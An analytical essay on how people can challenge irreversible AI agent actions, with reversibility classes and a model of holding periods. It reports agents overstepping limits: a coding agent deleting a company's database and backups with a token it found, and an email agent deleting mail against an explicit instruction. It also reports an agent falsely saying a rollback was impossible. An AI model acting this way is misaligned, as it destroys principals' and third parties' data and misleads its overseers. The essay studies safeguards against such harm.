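# Challenging irreversible AI agent actions before or after they happen

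## What does it mean to contest an AI agent's action, and why does timing matter?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. An affected party is anyone whose interests an action touches, such as a colleague whose file the agent edits or a customer whose booking it changes. They may never have dealt with the agent or its principal. To contest an action is to raise a challenge with someone who can stop, change or remedy it.

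Most writing on how people can challenge machines is about decisions, and the standard example is a refused loan. A bank refuses an applicant because its model's estimate of how likely she is to repay falls below a threshold. She complains that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and a reviewer checks, agrees and grants the loan. She may have lost something because of the delay, perhaps even the house she wanted, but the bank can still give her the loan. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and this kind of right is easiest to picture when the decision can still be changed.

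Suppose an agent cleaning up a firm's storage deletes the only copy of a customer's records. The customer can complain the next morning, but even a reviewer who fully agrees can't recover the records.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, together with its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*, and businesses that used PocketOS lost access to customer records and bookings until the company recovered its data two days later. A Swedish reality competition seems to have fared worse. An agent reportedly deleted the entire final cut of its coming season, according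 to Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

### From order to finality

The timeline of each of these actions starts when the principal gives the agent a task and some permissions. Later, the agent orders a particular step, such as a delete command. The step is executed when it takes place, and it becomes final when the system that executed it can no longer reverse it. The value of an objection changes between these points.

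| When the objection arrives | What it can still achieve | Example: a deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Prevention | The delete command never runs |
| After execution, before finality | Reversal | Someone restores the data from a surviving copy |
| After finality | Redress only | The firm pays, apologises or rebuilds what it can |

Contestation is ex ante if the challenge can take effect before the action is executed, and ex post if it begins afterward. The difference hardly matters for a refused loan, because the bank can reverse the refusal for months. But an AI agent may leave only a fraction of a second between order and execution, and nobody outside the system knows that the interval exists. People can use it to challenge the action only if someone builds in a holding period, a fixed delay before the action runs or becomes final.

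It is also hard for the people affected by an action to tell whether it is final. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described three months of reservations as gone, but the company recovered its data, so the action was not final even though it had been executed.

Reversing an action in the system also doesn't always put the affected party back where they were. The businesses that could not see their bookings that weekend got the data back, but this did not undo the disruption they had already experienced. For the purposes of a right to contest, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its consequences for the affected party, which can happen in several ways. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that reverting a file on one machine does not retract a release that others have already copied. They want developers to describe "undo" in terms of consequences rather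 than commands.

### Rival definitions of contestability

A system is contestable if people can effectively challenge what it does. In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI and received more than 130 written submissions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on the subject. These broadly treated contestability as a protection for individuals that should work through the same processes as challenges to human decisions, but there was no consensus on what it is.

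In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define contestability narrowly, as giving the person a decision concerns enough information to demand its revocation. They distinguish it from justification, which is about whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which tells a rejected applicant what to change to get a favorable decision in the future. Contestability applies to a past decision that she believes is wrong. They separate the three because each requires different information. For example, an applicant who learns that the model would have accepted her if she were of another race has grounds to challenge the decision, but she has not learned anything she could change to be accepted next time.

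Two details of their account matter for agents. They use "revocation" as shorthand that also covers review, correction, reconsideration and rerunning the procedure. They also distinguish a triggering standard, the evidence needed to start a review, from an overturn standard, the evidence needed to reverse the decision. Contestability in their sense requires only the triggering standard.

Most of this does not help once the records have been deleted. A rerun would at best produce a correct decision to keep files that no longer exist. The customer can still seek a review, and she may have ample evidence to open an inquiry. But even if she meets the overturn standard and a reviewer declares the deletion wrong, she might be no better off, because the records would still be gone.

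The formal definition in Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, has the same problem. Let *y* be the applicant's true state, 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not, and let *d* be the bank's decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The decision is normatively contestable if *d* ≠ *y*. It is epistemically contestable if *d* differs from the decision that her true features *x* would warrant, where the bank should lend if the probability of repayment given *x* exceeds its chosen threshold *τ*. Neither condition includes time, so if the definition is applied to agents, a wrongful deletion stays contestable forever because it stays wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. One of them, overlooked information that would have changed the result, fits the deletion exactly,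 since the overlooked information is that these were the only copies. But their examples are loans, job applications and accusations of cheating, where a decision-maker who accepts the evidence can usually still act on it.

Other definitions focus on procedure rather than information. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) describes mechanisms that let stakeholders dispute, review and revise automated outcomes. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats contestability as both a characteristic of a system and a process that obliges those responsible for the system to justify its behaviour to auditors and the people it affects. It models an appeal as a dialogue in which each side must answer the other's last argument or lose. The appeal is triggered by the system's output. This order is harmless with a loan model, because its output is a decision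 that can still be revised. But an agent's output may be the deletion itself, in which case those responsible must still justify it but can no longer revise it.

Some scholars extend contestation back to the design of a system. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Marco Almada's proposed minimum, that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision. Almada also wants a representative sample of stakeholders to take part in the design, so that fewer disputes arise later. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a broader framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which includes built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny. The framework covers the life of a system from the business case to monitoring after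 deployment.

A definition this wide is useful for irreversible actions because it includes safeguards that can block a deletion before it happens. Huang and Grote object that it also includes the question of whether to deploy a system at all, which needs different evidence from a dispute over one decision. Their objection applies to agents too. A developer can consult the public during design and install good safeguards, yet still not warn a customer whose records the agent is about to delete. Taking part in a design workshop doesn't let people object to a particular deletion that the agent orders months later.

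So the definitions don't cover the kind of objection that matters most for irreversible actions, in which the person who will be affected objects to a specific action while it is still pending. Almada's minimum could cover it if "a given automated decision" includes one that has not yet taken effect. Shi and DiFranzo describe a related problem, in which a system can offer control during use and a complaints channel afterwards without connecting them to the same action.

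Their audit of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, suggests that little has been written about the later steps. The tools an agent acts through were clear in 40 documents. A pause or check before a consequential action was clear in 6, a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way to challenge one in 1. That last document was a general work on contestable AI and did not describe an agent. One person did the main coding, and the sample favoured detailed documents. The counts cover only what builders and researchers chose to publish, so undisclosed controls may exist.

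### What a challenge can still do after finality

Whether a late challenge is worth making depends on its purpose. Contesting an action can correct the outcome, give the person a hearing, establish who is responsible, and improve later decisions. After an irreversible action, a challenge can no longer correct the outcome, but it can still serve the other three purposes.

When an action becomes final, the chance to correct it is the first thing lost. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), which is about courts, calls error correction the instrumental value of contestation. Sometimes a second action can offset the first, as a refund offsets a charge. The first action is then compensable, even though it can't be erased. A refund can't offset the leak of a document in this way, because the recipients still know what it says.

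It is harder to say whether a hearing loses its value after an irreversible act. Metikoš and van Domselaar also set out theories on which contestation has intrinsic value, because it respects a person's dignity whether or not the judgment changes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which people accept decisions when they experience voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and explanations they can understand. An organisation can offer all of these after an irreversible act, but the hearing then offers less. The same work describes contestation as "a credible second look", and a second look after a deletion can address blame and repair but not whether to delete. Anyone who thinks that respect partly means asking people before acting on them will not see a later hearing, however courteous, as equivalent to an earlier one.

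Someone can still be held responsible for an agent's failure after the damage is permanent, provided that the evidence survives. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats contestability as the mechanism for holding someone responsible when a system's decisions fall short of the relevant standards. The affected party has to be able to find out which action harmed them, on what authority the agent acted and which organisation answers for it. Shi and DiFranzo propose an identifier for each action, so that an outsider can point to it without access to the agent's full logs. They also warn that the system that acted may generate the explanation that justifies the act. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane published text generated by the agent, which said that nobody had asked it to delete anything. That text is much weaker evidence of why the deletion happened than a record of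 the commands and permissions, even though it reads like an admission.

Of the reasons to contest an action, improving later decisions is the one least weakened when the action can't be undone. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, observes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors in the whole system. An irreversible mistake can teach as much as a reversible one, and the lesson may be more valuable because the same agent may run for thousands of other principals. But the benefit goes to other people. If a customer's lost records lead to better protection for the next customer, that is a reason to compensate her, but it does little to make up for the loss.

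### Approval by the principal, objection by the affected party

When an agent asks for confirmation before a risky step, the person who answers is usually the principal or one of its employees. They are controlling their own agent, not contesting its action. An affected party contests the action by asking the principal, or someone with power over it, to answer for what the agent is about to do to them.

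Shi and DiFranzo note that a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. Of the 63 documents they audited, 30 clearly recognised effects on third parties, but they rarely provided for notifying those people or letting them challenge the action. In Shi and DiFranzo's view, the consent of the person who delegates does not settle whether an action that changes someone else's life is legitimate.

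The principal who approves an action and the person who contests it also have different interests. Huang and Grote call the relationship between a decision-maker and the person contesting its decision adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds the error. A principal wants the task finished and approves an action based on whether it fits the principal's own wishes, so it can approve an action that wrongs somebody else.

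The person who approves an agent's action may also not know something that a person affected by it knows. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan to delete dormant accounts. She understands the plan and wants it carried out, but she does not know that one account holds the only copy of a former customer's records. The former customer knows this and would tell her if asked.

Approval still protects outsiders when their interests match the principal's. PocketOS had as much reason as its clients to keep the database, and a confirmation request before the delete command might well have protected both. But as Shi and DiFranzo note, a checkpoint that appears after a payment or a sent message records consent too late.

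An objection can prompt a review without vetoing the action. Huang and Grote's triggering standard, under which evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to prompt a review, also works well for pending actions. Before execution, however, a review helps only if the action is paused until the review ends. Lawyers use the term "suspensive effect" for the rule that filing a challenge stops the action until the challenge is decided. A loan applicant can often manage without it, because the bank can reverse the refusal after the review. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file during the review, a ruling in the owner's favour comes too late to save it.

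## Which agent actions cannot be undone?

Stopping an action while a challenge is pending delays the principal. The case for stopping it is strongest when nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Agent actions fall into four rough classes, based on what a late objection can still change.

| Class | Meaning | Example | What a late objection can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | An edit to a private file that has a saved earlier version | Restoration, while the saved version lasts |
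| Compensable | A second action offsets the first | A mistaken charge, followed by a refund | Repayment, but not the weeks without the money |
| Pausable | A delay comes before finality, and someone can cancel during it | A payment scheduled for Friday | Cancellation until Friday |
| Irreversible | Nobody can restore or offset the consequences | A medical record sent to a stranger | Redress only |

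Database engineers have long distinguished reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these categories to AI agents and defines them formally. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where exec(*a*) is the effect of *a* on the world. In other words, doing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a second action can leave the world in an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no such second action exists or if the cost would be prohibitive. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a more intelligent agent can't recover the options an irreversible action has closed off, and that only different tools or moving the irreversible step later in the plan would help.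 Their proof follows directly from the definitions, so the conclusion applies to a particular action only if that action has been classified correctly.

"Pausable" describes timing, so it overlaps with the other classes. The scheduled payment is pausable until Friday and may be irreversible on Saturday. The delay can also come after execution. Many services use soft deletion, which hides deleted data immediately but keeps it for some days before erasing it.

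Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise treats a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

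Classifying an action is difficult partly because it is unclear whose acceptance counts. For Zhai and colleagues, compensation succeeds if the result fits the user's revised instructions, and for Waghmare and Sufi it succeeds if the principal accepts what is left over. Suppose a clinic's agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address. The clinic may be content with sending an apology and a request to delete the message, but the patient may not be. Since she would be the one to contest the disclosure, its class should depend on what the apology and request restore for her. The kind of secret also matters, since a diagnosis can't be replaced the way a company can replace a leaked password before anyone uses it.

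### Why an undo command is not enough

An action is not necessarily reversible just because the software has a command that looks like its opposite. Creating a file does not bring back the contents of a deleted one, although deleting a file undoes creating it. Even a command that restores the contents may leave other effects in place. Besides the copied release, Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a snapshot that restores an agent's files but does not withdraw a notification the agent has already sent.

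Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price on a company's website. The company has the old page and can put it back itself, so it meets the first two conditions. If customers have already ordered at the wrong price, the third condition fails, because restoring the page doesn't cancel their orders.

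Restoring the old state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that a second person had changed after the agent's edit. Putting back the saved copy erased the second person's work in all eight cases. A more careful procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs and left the file alone when they were on the same line. In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had added since. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results show that an undo can destroy later work, but not how often it does.

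Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. In tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

This makes it hard to label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 agent tools, and marked 115 as irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of the 536, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. These ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

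Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not by itself undo its effects on the outside world. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that returns to a saved checkpoint can repeat completed actions, including payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments or deletions, were even rarer.

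### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case is a good test of the classes because people would have disagreed about which one the deletion belonged in. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports Crane's account of the incident. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the company's cloud provider, Railway, keeps a database.

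The volume held the live data, including the reservations and new customer signups. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the account. Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for any other program with a valid token. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours, but the route the agent used had no such delay.

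PocketOS also lost its backups because Railway tied them to the volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation page lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In either case, PocketOS had no copy it could restore by itself, so the deletion already failed Waghmare and Sufi's second condition.

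Railway initially indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane then contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes, apparently in full. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups.

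Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is the customer's post on Railway's support forum, asking whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway held disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, a copy of that database may have existed too. Unlike this customer, Crane had complained publicly and reached the chief executive. Customers can't count on a recovery that depends on whom they reach.

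Agents are also unreliable sources on whether their actions can be undone. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data.

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on May 1, that it would now keep volumes deleted by this route for 48 hours. This gave customers time to reverse a deletion that they had to treat as irreversible in April. The 48 hours would have outlasted the 30-hour disruption at PocketOS, but the change mainly helps the account holder. A rental company whose bookings are on the volume has no obvious way to learn that the 48 hours have started.

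A documented recovery window can also fail in practice. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes accidentally deleting a volume that held only development data, reattaching it to a service before the deadline, and still being unable to open it.

### Time and accumulation

An action that can be undone at first may become irreversible if nobody reverses it in time. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup contains the error. The customer can restore older data only if they also scheduled weekly or monthly backups, which are kept for 27 and 89 days respectively. The person whose record is wrong may not find out until much later, such as when they next try to use the service.

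Steps that are harmless individually can also cause permanent harm together. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually doesn't either. But the web address an agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an agent that reads the file and then opens the page may permanently disclose the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi's software handles this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any step that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

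*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a task limits how later steps can be corrected. If an agent buys a nonrefundable flight for the wrong week and then books a hotel and a car to match, the traveller can cancel the hotel and the car, but that doesn't help much while she still has the wrong flight.

In February 2026, the speed at which small actions accumulate caught out Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had tried OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her main one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reproduces her X post, in which she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her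 phone and had to run to her computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she suspected that the larger inbox had overfilled the agent's working memory. When that happens, the agent compresses the earlier part of the session and can lose an instruction.

A deleted email can often be recovered, since mail services commonly keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks. The deletion becomes final if the agent empties the folder, or if the service empties it before the owner notices which messages are missing. Yue was watching and had every right to stop the agent, but it kept deleting emails until she reached the machine. Someone waiting for her reply to one of those emails would have had no reason to suspect that it had been deleted.

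### How common are irreversible actions?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the interface customers use to build on the company's Claude models. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable, so the figure depends partly on how irreversibility is defined.

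The 0.8% estimate also depends on how Claude, which did the labelling, applied the definition. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, which may show that an agent deleted a file but often won't show whether a backup exists or whether a colleague has since built on the change. Because the researchers couldn't link separate calls into sessions, the estimate misses reversible steps that together have a permanent effect. It could instead be too high, because some of the calls came from tests, so part of the 0.8% may be payments or messages that never reached anyone.

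The sample covers one provider over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of it. Coding agents edit the same files repeatedly, and most of those edits are easy to reverse. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, these agents count heavily in the result. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for agents that handle travel or customer complaints.

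Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software tools accounted for 90% of downloads, so the concentration in software isn't peculiar to Anthropic's customers. But tools that change something, such as by editing files, sending emails or moving money, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Most of these tools served medium-stakes work, though financial transactions were growing fast. If the shift toward tools that change something has continued, the 0.8% figure may already be out of date.

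The 0.8% figure is much lower than the 21% of tools that were irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's list, but it measures the share of calls rather than tools. An email tool appears once in a list of tools, while an agent may edit files hundreds of times for every email it sends. Irreversible steps can still be common in a day's work. At 0.8%, an agent that makes 125 calls during a job takes one such step on average, although these steps probably cluster in certain kinds of work. A holding period that applied only to them would leave more than 99% of calls unaffected. However, the software would have to identify them beforehand, and Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels only about half the time.

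## How long is it worth waiting for an objection?

A holding period delays every action it covers, but it helps only when an action is a mistake and somebody objects in time. Economists studied a similar trade-off in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued for marking down the expected benefits of an irreversible project because it closes off options. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that authorities could preserve or log. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, when they may know more about its value, whereas logging it now would prevent them from using anything they learn later.

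In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages choose irreversible actions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Keeping a choice open while information is still arriving has extra value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

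### Deleting an archive now or later

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old archive. Deleting it now would save $10,000 in storage costs, but there is a 30% chance that the archive will turn out to be worth $30,000, perhaps because a former customer needs the records. The expected loss is 0.3 × $30,000 = $9,000, which leaves an expected gain of $1,000. A company that compares only deleting the archive with keeping it would delete it.

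Now suppose the company can wait one period and find out whether anyone needs the archive. The extra storage reduces the saving from deletion to 9. There is a 70% chance that nobody needs the archive, in which case the company deletes it and gains 9. Otherwise the company keeps it and neither gains nor loses. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

All of this advantage comes from learning. If the company waited and learned nothing, it would face the same gamble with a smaller saving, and deletion would net 9 − 9 = 0. Fisher (1997) makes the general point in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. Mathematically, choosing after the facts are known is on average at least as good as making one choice for all cases in advance.

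The advantage of waiting also depends on the deletion being permanent. If the company could restore the archive for free, it would delete it now and restore it if someone needed it, saving the first period's storage cost of 1 either way. The expected gain would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, which is better than waiting.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the value of learning if the company waits from the net gain from waiting. The value of learning is the difference between waiting with and without new information, which here is 6.3. The net gain is 5.3, because the company gives up the 1 it would have made by deleting immediately. Learning can have some value even when acting now is better. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should go ahead only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of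 the information gained by waiting. For the archive, waiting remains better until the delay uses up about 8.6 of the saving of 10.

The example assumes that the company is certain to find out, but in practice the former customer may never hear of the plan. If the chance that she speaks up in time is *s*, waiting nets 6.3*s*, so it beats immediate deletion only if *s* is above about 16%.

*Metis AI* (2026) applies this theory to AI and argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. That is true of a system that compares only deleting with keeping. But a system that also considers waiting before deciding, and estimates the odds correctly, will wait, because 6.3 is more than 1. The mistake comes from leaving out the option to wait, and maximising expected value doesn't require that.

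### A model of a holding period

A real holding period could last an hour or a month, and an objection could arrive at any point during it. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the best length depends on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Probability that the action is a mistake | 0.02 |
| *L* | Loss to the affected party if a mistaken action goes ahead | $10,000 |
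| *r* | Share of that loss that later redress makes good | Varies |
| *d* | Cost of each day of delay | $5 |
| *τ* | Average time a valid objection takes to arrive | 2 days |

If the action is a mistake, the chance that a valid objection has arrived by day *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*). With *τ* at two days, this is 39% after one day, 63% after two and 95% after six. A valid objection saves the part of the loss that redress would not have covered, (1 − *r*)*L*. The net benefit of holding an action for *t* days is therefore

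*e*(1 − *r*)*L*(1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)) − *dt*.

To find the best length, compare the benefit of waiting slightly longer with its cost. The benefit per extra day is (*e*(1 − *r*)*L*/*τ*) exp(−*t*/*τ*), which shrinks as time passes because most of the valid objections have already arrived. The cost per extra day is always *d*. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *τ* ln(*e*(1 − *r*)*L* / (*dτ*)).

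If this is negative, the cost of delay exceeds the benefit from the start and the best hold is zero.

| Share of loss made good later | Best hold | Chance of a valid objection by then, if the action is a mistake | Net benefit per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 days | 95% | $160 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 days | 90% | $67 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 days | 50% | $3 |
| 0.95 or more | None | – | $0 |

Software engineers use the same formula to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes Goel and Okumoto's original version, in which testing finds faults quickly at first and then more slowly, each fault costs more to fix after release, and each day of testing costs money. The best testing time can be zero if testing or delay is expensive enough.

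The best hold grows with the logarithm of the loss. A loss ten times as large adds only 4.6 days, because by then almost everyone who is going to object has done so.

As *τ* rises from two days, the best hold lengthens to about 15 days, then shortens. It reaches zero when a valid objection takes 40 days on average, because the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of catching so few mistakes. Where people are slow to object, faster notice may therefore do more good than a longer hold. The model also assumes that every mistake would eventually meet an objection. If only 5% of mistakes affect someone who hears about the action, the expected benefit falls to a twentieth and the best hold is again zero, even with no redress, because a hold that the affected parties don't know about mostly just delays the action.

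Some holding periods can reveal a reason to object. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, waits 7 to 30 days before it deletes a customer's encryption key, because data encrypted with a deleted key usually becomes unreadable for good. The key stops working when the wait begins, and the customer can set an alarm that reports any attempt to use it. A program that tries to use the key will therefore fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion. But some keys have a public part that outsiders can download and use to encrypt messages to the customer. These outsiders receive no notice, and the alarm can't detect use outside AWS, so they may go on encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read.

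Waiting can't reveal problems that appear only once the agent acts. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on companies adopting AI, treats a small trial as a way to learn things that companies would not learn by waiting alone. An agent due to send 10,000 notices could send 50 first and see who complains. This would protect the other 9,950 people, but the first 50 would already have received their notices.

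The model also has to count what redress costs whoever provides it. If restoring a backup for a few dollars recovers 95% of the loss, little harm remains and a hold isn't worth its cost. If the principal instead pays the affected party $9,500, the principal bears most of the loss, but the total is still $10,000. Counting both parties' losses, the best hold is again six days, even if the money fully compensates the affected party.

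The share of the loss a principal expects to pay also affects how long a hold it will choose on its own. A principal that expects to pay 90% of the loss would choose a hold of about 5.8 days. One that expects to pay nothing would choose no hold, since it would bear the cost of the delay and none of the loss. Principals therefore have the least reason to provide a hold when affected parties can't expect redress, which is when those parties need one most.

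### Unfounded objections and busy reviewers

Some people will object to actions that are not mistakes. Suppose each pending action has a 5% chance per day of drawing an unfounded objection, and each such objection costs $100 in reviewing time and extra delay. This adds $5 to the daily cost of holding an action. Without redress, the best holding period falls from 6 days to 4.6. If redress covers 90% of the loss, holding the action is no longer worthwhile.

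These figures still depend on a reviewer always being free. Suppose a company's agents order 1,000 such actions a day and the company holds each for six days. About 6,000 actions are pending at any time, and they attract about 300 unfounded objections and 19 valid ones a day. If the reviewers can handle only 100 objections a day, the backlog grows by more than 200 a day. If every objection stops the action until a reviewer rules on it, more and more legitimate actions get stuck. If objections don't stop the action, most of the valid objections are still unread when the hold ends.

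When reviewers can't read every objection, a shorter hold can prevent more mistakes. With a six-day hold and no way to tell which objections are valid, the reviewers reach about 6 of the 19 valid ones each day. With a hold of a day and a half, only about 86 objections arrive each day, 11 of them valid, and the reviewers can read them all.

The company could also choose more carefully which objections to read first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a similar queue, in which several agents send questions to one person. The paper proves that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, this method cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The paper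 assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know the relevant probabilities. A company reviewing objections could not count on either assumption.

The agents in their model can keep working on other parts of a task while a question is pending, and can withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. Similarly, after a customer objects to a deletion, an agent could continue with the rest of the cleanup and check whether another copy of her records exists. The delay would then hold up less work, and in some cases the reviewer would no longer have to decide anything.

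Some blockchain systems use deposits to discourage unfounded challenges. Optimistic rollups process transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain and then post the results there, where they become final unless someone successfully challenges them within a set period. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) explains that a claim about the results comes with a deposit, and the losing side of a dispute forfeits its money. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a version in which anyone can bring a challenge, but a limit of about 6.4 days prevents anyone from prolonging a dispute indefinitely.

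Deposits would work badly for the former customer whose records are in the archive, because she may have a valid objection but not the money. Software can also decide a rollup dispute because the calculation has only one correct result, whereas someone has to judge whether her records are worth keeping.

*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain on which agents deal with each other, allows one hour for a common type of challenge. Software needs at most about 12 minutes to fetch the data, recheck it and submit a proof, and the rest of the hour is a safety margin. According to Berger and colleagues, the major rollups allow about a week, mainly because an attacker might block honest challenges and the Ethereum community could need that long to respond. A hold for human objectors should also allow more time than the average objection takes, because a company that stands to gain from an action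 may send the notice late or make the objection form hard to find, and people go on holiday.

### Unknown odds

Nobody knows the value of *e* for an action that an agent has never taken, but moderate errors in *e* often matter little. If a company uses the six-day hold and the true probability of a mistake is 1% or 4%, it ends up only $2 or $3 worse off per action than with the best hold. A wrong estimate of how quickly people object is more costly. If valid objections take 10 days on average instead of two, a six-day hold catches fewer than half of the mistakes and leaves the company $20 worse off per action than the best hold, which is about two weeks. An accurate estimate of *e* also matters more when it is a close call whether to hold at all. At *r* = 0.9, halving the probability of a mistake makes it best not to hold.

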